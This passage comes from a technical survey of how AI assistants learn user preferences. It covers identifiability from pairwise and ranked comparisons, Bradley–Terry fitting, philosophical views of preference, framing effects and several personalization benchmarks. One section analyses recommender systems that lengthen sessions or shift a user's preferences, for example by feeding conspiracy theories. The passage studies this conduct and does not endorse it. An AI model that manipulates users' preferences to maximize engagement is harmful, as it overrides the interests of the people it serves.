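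The researchers count regret for both displayed answers. The system has to show two different styles, so even a perfect system would incur some regret by showing the second-best one. The researchers subtract this unavoidable part. On three groups of new students, the system removed 48, 44 and 46 percent of the remaining regret that random pairs would cause. That was 54 to 57 percent of the reduction a program could achieve if it used the same features and already knew each student's best-fitting weights at the first question. These scores reflect what the system learned from both earlier students and the current one.

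The students were language models playing written profiles, so the test shows that the method works when users behave according to the profiles. Two authors also judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students. The choices of the model that played the students matched one author's 74 percent of the time and the other's 73 percent. The two authors' choices matched each other about 70 percent of the time.

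### Why two-way comparisons can hide the mix

A system has to know how preferences are distributed among users to start from the right estimate. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram et al., 2025) uses results from econometrics to show that choices between two responses are not enough to identify this distribution, even with infinitely many users, if each user supplies only a limited amount of data. Rankings of three or more responses do identify it, even if they are incomplete.

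A small example shows what goes wrong. An assistant offers a short, a medium and a long answer, with lengths −1, 0 and +1. A user's utility is θ times the length, so a positive θ means a taste for long answers and a negative θ a taste for short ones. Users follow the logit rule. Compare three populations:

| Population | Longer answer's share of any two-way choice | Medium answer's share of three-way choices |
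|---|---|---|
| Everyone has θ = 0 | 50% | 33% |
| Half have θ = 1, half θ = −1 | 50% | 24% |
| Half have θ = 2, half θ = −2 | 50% | 12% |

Under the logit rule, a user with −θ is as likely to take the shorter answer as a user with θ is to take the longer one. The two halves of the population together therefore choose each answer equally often in every two-way comparison. An assistant that sees one such choice per user cannot distinguish people who don't care about length from people who care a great deal but disagree with each other. A three-way choice distinguishes the two groups, because users with strong tastes in either direction avoid the medium answer.

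Knowing which answers came from the same person also helps. If an assistant offers each user the long and the short answer twice, indifferent users repeat their first choice half the time, while users with θ = 1 or −1 repeat it 79 percent of the time. But two answers per user to the same question reveal only the average and the spread of users' choice probabilities, and many different mixes of users share both. If a company deletes user identifiers from its comparison data, it can estimate only the average.

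### What a single score recovers from many people

Developers often pool everyone's comparisons instead of modeling the mix. They fit one score r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x, assuming that people choose y over y′ with the logit probability for the difference between the scores. This use of the logit rule is called the Bradley–Terry model. In the answer-length example, giving the three answers equal scores makes the model fit all the two-way choices perfectly, whichever of the three populations produced them. But equal scores describe everyone only in the first population, and they don't describe anyone in the other two.

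Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask when such scores exist. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a recorded comparison has y as the winner and y′ as the loser. Scores that reproduce all the choice frequencies exist if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair that the data compare,

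P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

One consequence is that the odds around any cycle must multiply to 1. If people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, they must choose A over C at 4 to 1.

A population can violate this even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These 2-to-1 odds multiply to 8 around the cycle, so no scores fit them.

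Developers can still fit the model, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fitted scores minimize the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice frequencies and the predicted ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, so the fitted scores depend on which comparisons were collected.

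In the example with three groups, suppose the data never compare A with C. The model then fits the recorded pairs perfectly, ranks A first, and predicts that 80 percent of users prefer A to C, when only a third do. If the data never compare A with B instead, the model again fits perfectly but ranks B first. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and the developer can't detect the problem from the model's fit in either case.

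Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to guarantee that the model fits. If winners and losers come from two separate sources, and the choice of one doesn't depend on the other once the prompt is fixed, suitable scores always exist. The score of a response is

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the source of winners and the source of losers produce y. A developer can arrange this on purpose, by generating one response with a good model and another with a bad one. But the score then measures which source probably wrote the response. It reflects what users want only if they prefer whatever distinguishes the first source from the second.

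### A test on real preferences

A model can predict users' choices accurately without having learned their preferences. LoRe is a method that learns shared features and a weight vector for each user. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that LoRe's released code mistakenly stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore identify preferred responses by their punctuation, and it predicted about 98 percent of new choices correctly. When the researchers formatted both sides alike, accuracy fell to about 59 percent, no better than a general reward model (a model trained to score responses) that had no information about individual users.

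Their own method splits each user's weights into two parts,

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is what distinguishes user u. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward function for the whole population, so comparing predictions with and without the individual terms shows how much they contribute. The weights can be negative, which LoRe doesn't allow. With a single feature, LoRe cannot represent two people of whom one likes what the other dislikes.

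The researchers first checked that the method could find individual preferences they had built into 60 artificial users. These users judged the same responses and disagreed about 37 percent of the response pairs. A single reward function for everyone predicted 52 percent of new choices correctly, while users' own functions predicted 91 percent.

They then planted preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries compared responses from language models. They kept the real responses but gave each user one of two opposite tastes along one direction. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy on new choices rose from 54 percent without the planted tastes to 83 percent with them. Fitting a separate function for each user reached 88 percent, and fitting a single function for everyone reached 57 percent.

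On the unmodified PRISM data, the individual terms δ_u gave no reliable benefit. The function fitted to a user predicted that user's choices about as well as a function fitted to someone else. The same was true on Community Alignment, a dataset with far more comparisons per person, where removing every δ_u changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Neither restricting the test to the people with the most data nor removing the penalty that keeps the individual terms small made a difference.

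The shared part did help. It predicted about 67 percent of new choices on Community Alignment, compared with 64 percent for the general reward model, and it worked equally well for people the method had never seen. When the researchers adapted it to 60 new users, the predictions got slightly worse:

| Choices from the new user | Shared part only | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
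| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five choices, the method mostly fitted noise. With more, it got closer to the shared prediction but never beat it.

These people may have agreed about most of the responses, but Eldagla and colleagues don't conclude that they did. The preferences they planted in PRISM were strong and divided people into two neat groups, so the same method could have missed weaker or more varied ones. Even among the artificial users, it matched only about half to their own planted preferences.

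The artificial users also met the theory's assumptions unusually well. Their utilities were weighted sums of features that the model could compute from the text, their weights never changed, and they never chose wrongly. The researchers discarded pairs of responses when a user was nearly indifferent between them, which left a gap like the one Kang assumes. None of this is guaranteed for real users, who might want brevity in one conversation and detail in the next, or care about an aspect of the response that the features don't capture. The experiment doesn't show which assumption failed, or whether the individual differences were too small to matter.

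Kang tried to explain why personalized methods beat general ones in some studies and not in others. The assumptions of Kang's theorem rule out a lack of user diversity, so that can't be the explanation within the theorem. On Community Alignment, the fitted preferences of different users pointed in almost the same direction, much like the weights (1, 0) and (2, 0). If those fits are accurate, the shared reward function serves these users well, but their choices provide little information about what a person with different tastes would want.

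A developer can run the same check before promising anyone a personalized assistant. It requires only a few held-out choices from each user and the preferences fitted to someone else. If the other person's preferences predict the user's choices as well as the user's own fitted preferences do, the system hasn't yet learned anything useful that is specific to that user.

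## Whether there is one stable preference to find

If preferences fitted to a user predict that user's choices no better than preferences fitted to a stranger, the system may have too little data, or the user may have no settled preference. The theorems so far assume a settled preference. In their flight example, the user's w is the same on Monday and Friday, does not depend on how the assistant sorts the flights, and does not change in response to what the assistant shows.

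### States of mind or patterns of choice

Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman treat a preference as a state of mind, a view known as mentalism. On his account, a person who prefers A to B ranks A higher, taking into account everything relevant to the choice, and this ranking, together with their beliefs, causes what they choose. Many economists hold a view known as behaviorism, on which preferring A to B means only that the person chooses A over B, or would if they had both options.

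In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states behind people's choices. They point out that economists can hold this view even if choices are their only evidence, just as archaeologists study pots to learn how people lived. Their main argument is that other sciences accept what their best theories include, even if nobody can observe it directly. Physicists believe in electrons on these grounds, and the best theories of decision-making include preferences, so Dietrich and List conclude that economists should believe in preferences.

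Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest a large, a medium and a small apple. The guest would take the largest at home but politely takes the medium one. When the host offers only the medium and the small apple, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of manners, seeking the host's approval, or expressing a complicated preference about apples in company. All three explanations fit the choices, but a truthful guest could say which is right. They conclude that economists should use evidence such as verbal reports as well as choices.

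Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends behaviorism, the view that preferences are just choices. In everyday life, people explain their choices by broad desires, such as wanting coffee. But whether someone takes the coffee also depends on the circumstances, so decision theory needs much more specific options, such as coffee in the morning, on a day when the person isn't running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. Thoma argues that people often have no attitudes toward anything so specific. Under behaviorism, economists don't have to invent such attitudes, and the same theory can cover habit, impulse and deliberation.

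Critics of behaviorism reply that choices also depend on beliefs. A traveler who wrongly thinks the fast flight has sold out will book the slow one despite preferring the fast one. Thoma accepts in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that economists must take beliefs into account when they describe the options. She argues that preferences can still be choices, provided that the options are the flights the traveler thought were available.

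For a behaviorist, the assistant has recognized the preference once it knows what the user would choose from every menu in the stated class. The thrifty, self-defeating and indifferent travelers then share one preference, because they would choose the same flight from any menu. This removes Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, but it also rules out the possibility that a user consistently chooses what they don't prefer. For a mentalist, the travelers' preferences differ, and the assistant has to find out which state of mind produces the bookings. It can use messages and response times as evidence, but it needs assumptions about how these relate to the preference.

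### What people say drives their choices

Verbal reports can also conflict with choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI system to draft their emails. With the help of a language model, they wrote 16 scenarios covering every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether it took much effort to write, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine or new. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each compared 15 pairs of scenarios, picking the one in each pair for which they would rather have a draft. They then ranked the four features by importance.

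Urgency came first in these rankings, with an average rank of 2.06, narrowly ahead of effort at 2.18. But in the choices people made across the 16 scenarios, how strongly they wanted a draft had a correlation of 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency. The correlation for the other two features was 0.24, too weak to be statistically significant with so few scenarios.

The researchers then used three sets of weights to predict the choices:

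| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.2 percent, so none of the three did very well. The weights in the last row also had an advantage, because the researchers derived them from the same 750 choices. The participants gave only a ranking, in which urgency and effort were nearly tied, so the 40 and 30 percent in the first row didn't come from them.

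The zero for urgency is an average over everyone, so opposite tastes may have cancelled out, as they did with long and short answers. But Lai and colleagues also compared each person's ranking with that person's own choices. The correlation was 0.09 for people comfortable with AI and −0.55 for people uncomfortable with it. This suggests that the mismatch isn't only a result of averaging, although 15 choices are little evidence of how one person weighs four features.

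Despite the paper's title, the participants explained their choices and never predicted them. People can know which email they want help with without knowing why. Urgency appeared in 20 percent of the reasons people gave while choosing, but in 66 percent of their reflections afterwards. The researchers suggest that urgent emails come to mind more easily because they are stressful, and that a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid effort.

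To predict when a user will want a draft, an assistant should therefore give more weight to the user's choices than to their general account of the reasons for them. But the study gives no reason to doubt a user who asks for help with one particular email. It also doesn't show that choices are the better guide to what benefits the user, because the choices were answers about imaginary emails and nobody received a draft. When a user's stated rule and their choices conflict, the assistant can show them the pattern in their choices and ask which to follow. Lai and colleagues also recommend showing users what their choices reveal.

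### Preferences formed during the choice

The email study treats choices as evidence of a preference that people misdescribe. But people may also have no preference until a question prompts them to form one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence for this in gambling experiments that they began publishing in 1971. They offered people a gamble with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but, when asked to price each gamble, priced the second higher. Slovic and others proposed that people build their answer from whatever the question makes prominent, and that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize.

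The same could happen with flights. The user who paid $500 for the four-hour flight G, when the eight-hour flight H cost $200, values an hour at more than $75. Suppose the assistant asks what price would make G exactly as good as H, and the user says $480. That implies $70 an hour, so no single w fits both answers. One such conflict could be a slip, but random error is unlikely to explain it if the user gives the same two answers every time.

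The record fits two explanations. The user may have a fixed preference that one of the two questions distorts, but the assistant would then need to know which one, and the answers don't show this. Or the user may have constructed the preference in answering, and had not put a value on an hour until the assistant asked.

An assistant can avoid the dispute by assuming only that the user answers each kind of question consistently. It can estimate one weight from choices and another from prices, and look for decisions where the two agree. This user's choices imply that an hour is worth between $75 and $100, while the price they gave implies $70. Both estimates support paying $60 to save an hour and refusing to pay $110, but at $73 only the estimate from choices supports paying. If the user will pick the flight from a list, the choices are probably the better guide, because they resemble the decision.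 If the assistant will book on its own, it doesn't have that reason to favor either estimate.

### Choices that depend on the frame

Even when every question is a choice, the answer can depend on the frame, meaning a feature of the presentation that shouldn't affect which option is better. Suppose a user acts as if w = 0.7 when the assistant sorts flights by price, and as if w = 0.4 when it sorts them by duration. The user values an hour at about $43 in the first case and $150 in the second.

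Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking options only where a person's choices agree across frames. They call option x unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. This user chooses flight C ($200, 5 hours) over flight D ($500, 4 hours) in both sort orders, so C is unambiguously better. The user chooses A over B in one sort order and B over A in the other, so neither is unambiguously better.

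The relation cannot contain a cycle. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, a person offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because a better one would always be available. But they have to choose something, so no such cycle exists. The same argument works for any number of options, as long as they can all appear on one menu. Every finite menu therefore contains at least one option with no better alternative on that menu.

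With this relation, an assistant has to assume only that some comparisons come out the same way in every frame, not that a complete ranking lies behind every choice. To find out which comparisons these are, it needs a record in which both the frames and the options vary. If it always sorted by price, it would see a consistent user with w = 0.7 and would not discover how easily that weight changes with the sort order.

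One objection is that the relation may rank too few options. For the flight user, it does not rank an hour against any price between $43 and $150. Adding frames can only remove comparisons, and a single choice made half asleep can remove one. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. But the analyst needs evidence from outside the choices to decide which ones to discard, and that decision can determine the result.

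A consistent error can also count as a preference under this relation. Suppose a user never notices baggage fees, and so always takes a $200 flight with an $80 fee over an otherwise identical $250 flight with no fee. Because the error occurs in every frame, the relation ranks the flight with the fee higher, even though it costs $30 more in total. If the analyst discards the choices in which the user overlooked the fee, no choices remain to rank the two flights.

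Someone also has to decide what counts as a frame. Sort order presumably does, but travelling for work rather than on holiday is a good reason to want a different flight. Sen's polite guest is harder to classify. The guest takes the medium apple over the small one when a large apple is present, and the small one otherwise. If the options are described only as apples, the relation leaves the medium and small ones unranked, and the guest's good manners count as inconsistency.

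### Two preferences in one person

Someone at a party may empty a bowl of chips while hoping the host won't refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply this example to online platforms. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, called system 1, and a forward-looking self, called system 2. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

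The user consumes a series of posts or videos. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but system 1 carries on to the next item with probability p. Each item has an average value of v while system 2 is interested and none afterwards, and always takes time worth W. If the user visits at all, their expected net value and the expected number of items are

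net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Take two users with v = 4 and W = 1:

| | Items while system 2 is interested | Items after that | Total items | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| q = 0.5, p = 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Both users consume six items on average, but the first gets seven times as much value from a visit. Not counting the first item, the length of a session is the sum of two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p. Swapping q and p swaps the waiting times but doesn't change the distribution of their sum, so every session length has the same probability for both users. The platform therefore can't identify the value of a visit from session lengths, however many it records.

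The mistake gets worse if the platform tries to help by making sessions longer. Suppose it shows the first user more compulsive content, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.9375 and leaves q and v unchanged. The average session grows from 6 items to 20, and the net value falls from 14 to zero. If p rises any further, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only p, the content that maximizes session length leaves the user with no net benefit. The platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats time spent as evidence of value.

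Longer sessions aren't always a bad sign. If the platform raises q or v instead, sessions get no shorter and users benefit. The platform therefore needs evidence that distinguishes system 1's preferences from system 2's. In the model, system 2 alone decides whether to visit, so a visit shows that the user expects it to be worthwhile, but not how worthwhile. A pause after each item might reveal more. If it stopped system 1 from carrying on automatically, the first user would consume five items on average and the second two.

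The weaker assumption is that one of the selves has a stable preference and controls some identifiable choices. Giving priority to system 2, the forward-looking self, is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It seems reasonable for chips, but a system that always gave that self priority would do so even for a user who plans never to enjoy anything.

### Preferences that the system changes

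An assistant may also change the preference it is trying to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the system's actions can affect both the outside world and the person's next cognitive state.

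In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state. In each state, Bob wants the system to follow his current preferences even after they change, so no course of action is best by both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. This ambiguity remains even when the system knows both of Bob's reward functions exactly, so better inference doesn't remove it.

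They compare eight rules for deciding which reward function should count. Five of them show the main difficulties:

| What counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Bob's judgment at each moment | The system converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's judgment at the end | The system converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's judgment at the start | If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
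| The judgment Bob would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on the views he would have reached alone |
| Agreement among all the judgments Bob could come to have | The system does nothing |

The first rule resembles a recommender system that adds up clicks over time. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 by Bob's original standard, but each later one gains 100 by his new standard, so the gains soon outweigh the loss. The third rule resembles learning a user's preferences once and then optimizing for them. Measuring them again wouldn't necessarily help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

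Serving the initial preference can also change it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. But he would hate being a poet. If the assistant kept serving his original ambition, he would keep writing and remain unhappy.

The other three rules don't solve the problem either. A system that isn't allowed to affect Bob's preferences at all can do very little. A system that considers only the next step may still show clickbait, which pleases users now but reduces their trust later. A designer who chooses one reward function as the correct one has to justify that choice.

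Carroll and colleagues' own rule, in the last row of the table, requires a course of action to be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It replaces the single fixed preference with a known set of possible ones and requires agreement among them, much as Bernheim and Rangel require agreement among frames. It permits influence that the person would welcome both before and after it, such as good tutoring. But if the possible reward functions disagree strongly enough, only doing nothing satisfies the rule, as in Bob's case.

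Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematical description of a case may not determine which rule is right. The conspiracy theories could be replaced with an exercise program that Bob dislikes at first and later values, without changing the rewards or transitions. Yet many people who object to the first kind of influence would welcome the second. To treat the two cases differently, an assistant needs information about what it is persuading Bob to do and which ways of changing his mind are acceptable.

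## Whether a language model extracts the preference its input contains

Even if a user has one stable preference and the record identifies it, a language model may miss it. The theorems so far describe the best possible reader. To measure how close a real model comes, researchers need records for which they already know the user's preference, so most of them invent the users.

### An ideal reader of five flight choices

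The flight task designed by Qiu and colleagues allows an unusually exact comparison, because a program can calculate what each record implies about the user's preferences. A simulated user's weight on each of the four flight features is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 on price is a strong preference for cheap flights and 1 a strong preference for expensive ones. There are 5⁴ = 625 possible users, or 624 excluding the one whose weights are all 0. In each of the five rounds, the assistant recommends a flight before it learns the user's choice.

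The ideal Bayesian assistant begins by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice it eliminates everyone who would have chosen differently. It then averages the weights of those who remain and recommends the flight that scores highest under the averages. To measure progress, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new menus after each round:

| Assistant | Correct after one choice | Correct after five choices |
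|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight language models, needed five choices to reach the accuracy the ideal assistant reached after one. Half of the models gained two points of accuracy or less from the last four choices. The people, who served 48 of the 624 users, learned more than most of the models but also fell far short of the ideal assistant.

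Qiu and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, described the flights in plain numbers, and extended the conversation from five rounds to 30. None of these remedies helped much. The failure of the longer conversations suggests that the models weren't short of evidence.

A system built purely to match the user's choices could score a little above 81 percent, because the ideal assistant picks the flight with the highest expected utility, while the score counts how often it picks the user's favorite. Suppose the record leaves a 60 percent chance that the user prefers flight X by 0.1 and a 40 percent chance that the user prefers flight Y by 2. Recommending X would match the user more often, but the ideal assistant recommends Y, because Y has an expected regret of 0.06, compared with 0.8 for X.

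### What training changed

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. One copy of each model learned to give the ideal assistant's recommendations. Another learned to recommend the flight the user really wanted. The ideal assistant was often wrong, especially in early rounds, yet imitating it worked better. The results for Gemma 2 9B after five rounds were typical:

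| Task | No extra training | Trained on users' true choices | Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The researchers had expected this because they thought the ideal assistant's guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and update. Another explanation is that after the first round those guesses depend only on the record, so a model can learn to reproduce them. The user's true choice also depends on weights that the record hasn't revealed yet, so a model trained on true choices has to learn from many answers it could not have predicted from its input.

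All 624 users appeared in the training conversations, so on the flight task a model could have learned what kinds of user exist as well as how to tell them apart. The hotel and shopping tasks are better evidence of a general skill because the models had not trained on either. The hotel task had the same structure as the flight task but new features, while the shopping task used real products and users with goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt.

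A trained model with 9 billion parameters also did much better than an untrained one with 70 billion. The small models were therefore large enough to make the inference, but they didn't make it without the training.

### What the model believes and what it recommends

Qiu and colleagues asked the models directly about the user's preferences, for example "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is ...", to separate what the models had inferred about the user from how they used it. They then fed the answers into the ideal assistant's formula for choosing a flight, which raised accuracy from 37 to 48 percent for the untrained Gemma 2 9B and from 51 to 57 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models had apparently inferred more about the user than their recommendations reflected. But the models' answers were still poor, and for Qwen 2.5 7B the method made accuracy slightly worse.

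A model's answer when asked may differ from what it relies on when recommending, so in an October 2026 follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the activations of the two trained copies of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the ideal assistant's beliefs from the model's activations. In both copies, the beliefs became readable in the middle layers. The probes' estimates were closer to the ideal assistant's beliefs in the copy that had imitated that assistant.

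The researchers then calculated which flight each copy should have recommended, given its decoded beliefs. The copy trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant on 84 percent of menus, and the calculated recommendations agreed on 86 percent, so this copy was already making good use of its beliefs. For the copy trained on users' true choices, agreement rose from 69 to 78 percent. Acting fully on its decoded beliefs would therefore have removed less than a third of its disagreements with the ideal assistant. The rest came from the beliefs themselves or from the probes' failure to read them accurately.

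A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tried changing the beliefs. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the ideal assistant was especially confident of a particular preference, such as for cheap flights, and blended the average into the model's activations during other conversations. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied a different one and stayed the same otherwise. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, the copy trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations was right 77 percent of the time, and the other copy was right 52 percent of the time, close to chance.

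Giving that weaker copy the better copy's beliefs raised its score to only 61 percent. The two copies therefore differ both in their beliefs about the user and in how they use those beliefs. In the upper layers, probes could still read the beliefs, but changing them no longer affected the recommendation. Anyone who defines recognition as forming a correct representation would have to decide whether a representation that doesn't affect the recommendation counts.

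These experiments used small models, and nobody can calculate an ideal answer for most conversations. For richer histories, researchers have to settle for labels.

### Finding the evidence that fits the situation

The simulated flight user wants the same things in every round. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 756 histories in which the user's preference depends on the situation. For example, a researcher wants to emphasize classical methods in a paper with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods in a paper with Dr. Park, who likes them. Each history contains eight earlier conversations. The user names the situation at the start of each conversation and gradually reveals the preference by complaining about the assistant's drafts. The model then receives a new request and must state which preference applies.

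A language model scores each answer by splitting the true preference and the one stated in the answer into separate requirements and comparing them. Precision is the share of the stated requirements that are correct, and recall is the share of the true requirements that the answer covers. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. Of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 had the highest F1, at 56 percent, with a precision of 49 percent and a recall of 65 percent.

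Much of the difficulty was in choosing which conversations to learn from. When Kim and colleagues kept only the conversations that shared the new request's preference, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 rose to 76 percent and Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 36 to 67 percent. The researchers also read 50 of the worst answers from DeepSeek-R1 and 50 from Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 had applied a preference from the wrong situation in 86 percent of its bad answers. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40 percent of its bad answers, and in another 50 percent it ignored the history and guessed from the request alone.

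In a third of the histories, the user had changed their mind, and most models did better on these than on the others. GPT-4o, for example, scored 48 percent on them and 42 percent on histories with no change or conflict. Models tended to rely on the latest conversations, which contain the current preference when the user has changed their mind. This approach would fail if the latest conversations concerned a different situation, so the higher scores don't necessarily show skill at tracking changing preferences.

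It isn't clear how high a perfect reader would score. Kim and colleagues had a language model pick out messages that might express each preference, and they accepted the preference as expressed if either of two annotators agreed. They rewrote the cases that failed, about 9 percent of the total. But checking selected messages for a known preference is easier than inferring it from a whole history. Several preferences might fit the same complaints, and all but one would count as mistakes.

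### Users who don't fit the stereotype

People often reveal their tastes while asking for something else. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents models with histories of 1,000 invented people, in which a request to polish an email, for example, shows what the user likes to eat. The model must then pick which of four replies suits that user. Six OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, mostly chose correctly less than half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random guessing.

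Accuracy was higher when the preference was typical of someone with the user's background. It averaged 48.9 percent for preferences that fit a stereotype, 41.6 percent for neutral ones and 33.0 percent for those that went against one.

Some of this gap could be reasonable, since a prior based on other users favors typical users over unusual ones. Suppose four in five people with a certain background like spicy food, and an email in the history is three times as likely to come from someone who dislikes it. The odds that this user likes spicy food are then 4 to 3, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about a user who dislikes it. If the email were nine times as likely to come from someone who dislikes it, the odds would be 9 to 4 that the user dislikes it, and an ideal reader would get both kinds of user right. Jiang and colleagues filtered out questions that a model could answer without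 the history, but they didn't measure how strong the evidence in the history was, so their 16-point gap doesn't separate errors that an ideal reader would also make from errors caused by neglecting the evidence.

The models' errors are harder to excuse when the preference belonged to someone else. Users sometimes paste in a friend's message, and the friend's tastes are weak evidence of the user's own. In such cases accuracy fell to 17.5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four replies, although it varied widely between models. Models would score that low if they regularly attributed the other person's taste to the user. In the theory's terms, they had the wrong behavior model, because they treated everything in the history as something the user wrote to express a view.

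Competing evidence appears to reduce accuracy more than length does. Jiang and colleagues shortened the histories from 128,000 tokens (word fragments) to 32,000 by removing conversations about code and mathematics, which no one would mistake for evidence about food, and accuracy didn't noticeably improve. It improved a great deal when Kim and colleagues removed irrelevant conversations that revealed other preferences of the same user.

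The histories contained more information than the OpenAI models extracted. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters, and it chose correctly 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.6 percent for GPT-5-Chat. A version that read the history in pieces, keeping only a short set of notes, reached 55.2 percent. The notes can't have added any information, so the trained model must have made better use of the history. Part of its advantage may still come from training on 18,000 questions produced by the same process as the test.

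GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the models in the flight and CUPID tests are older. Developers have since released much stronger models, and these scores don't show how well the newer models would do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 8 points higher than its predecessor on Kim and colleagues' test.

### What the benchmarks assume

Benchmark designers decide which properties of a record determine the user's preference, whereas a theory would have to prove that they do. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, April 2026) states its rule unusually clearly. The assistant in this benchmark books and searches through software functions, and has to fill in settings that the user leaves out. Under the rule, if a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, the assistant should choose an economy seat.

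Under this rule, a preference counts as present only if the user's past settings reflect it in at least two different functions, and if more settings support it than support a competing preference. The preference must also persist across sessions and vary between users, so that no single default suits everyone. Nearly half of the 459 histories contain some competing evidence.

Yoon and colleagues then vary how often the missing setting itself appears in the history. When the new request gives no other clue, accuracy, measured as F1, drops sharply once the model can't copy the answer:

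| | Setting appears repeatedly | Setting appears once | Setting never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, full history | 65% | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-5, full history | 53% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5 with verified notes | 82% | 76% | 40% |

The notes in the last row come from PREFINE, a method in which a language model describes the user's apparent preferences after each session. A checker compares this description with all the earlier sessions and sends it back for revision if they don't support it. The checking matters more than the revision. In tests on three smaller models, five rounds of revision gave an F1 of 13 percent on such requests without a checker and 58 percent with one.

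The rule makes it possible to score the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the preference can be identified from the record. Suppose thrifty users choose the cheaper setting 60 percent of the time, extravagant users choose it 40 percent of the time, and both are equally common. After nine cheap choices, the probability that the user is thrifty is 97 percent. After five cheap choices and four expensive ones, it is only 60 percent. Both records satisfy the majority requirement, so both would get the same label. The scoring would then reward an assistant for being sure that the user is thrifty even when the probability is only 60 percent.

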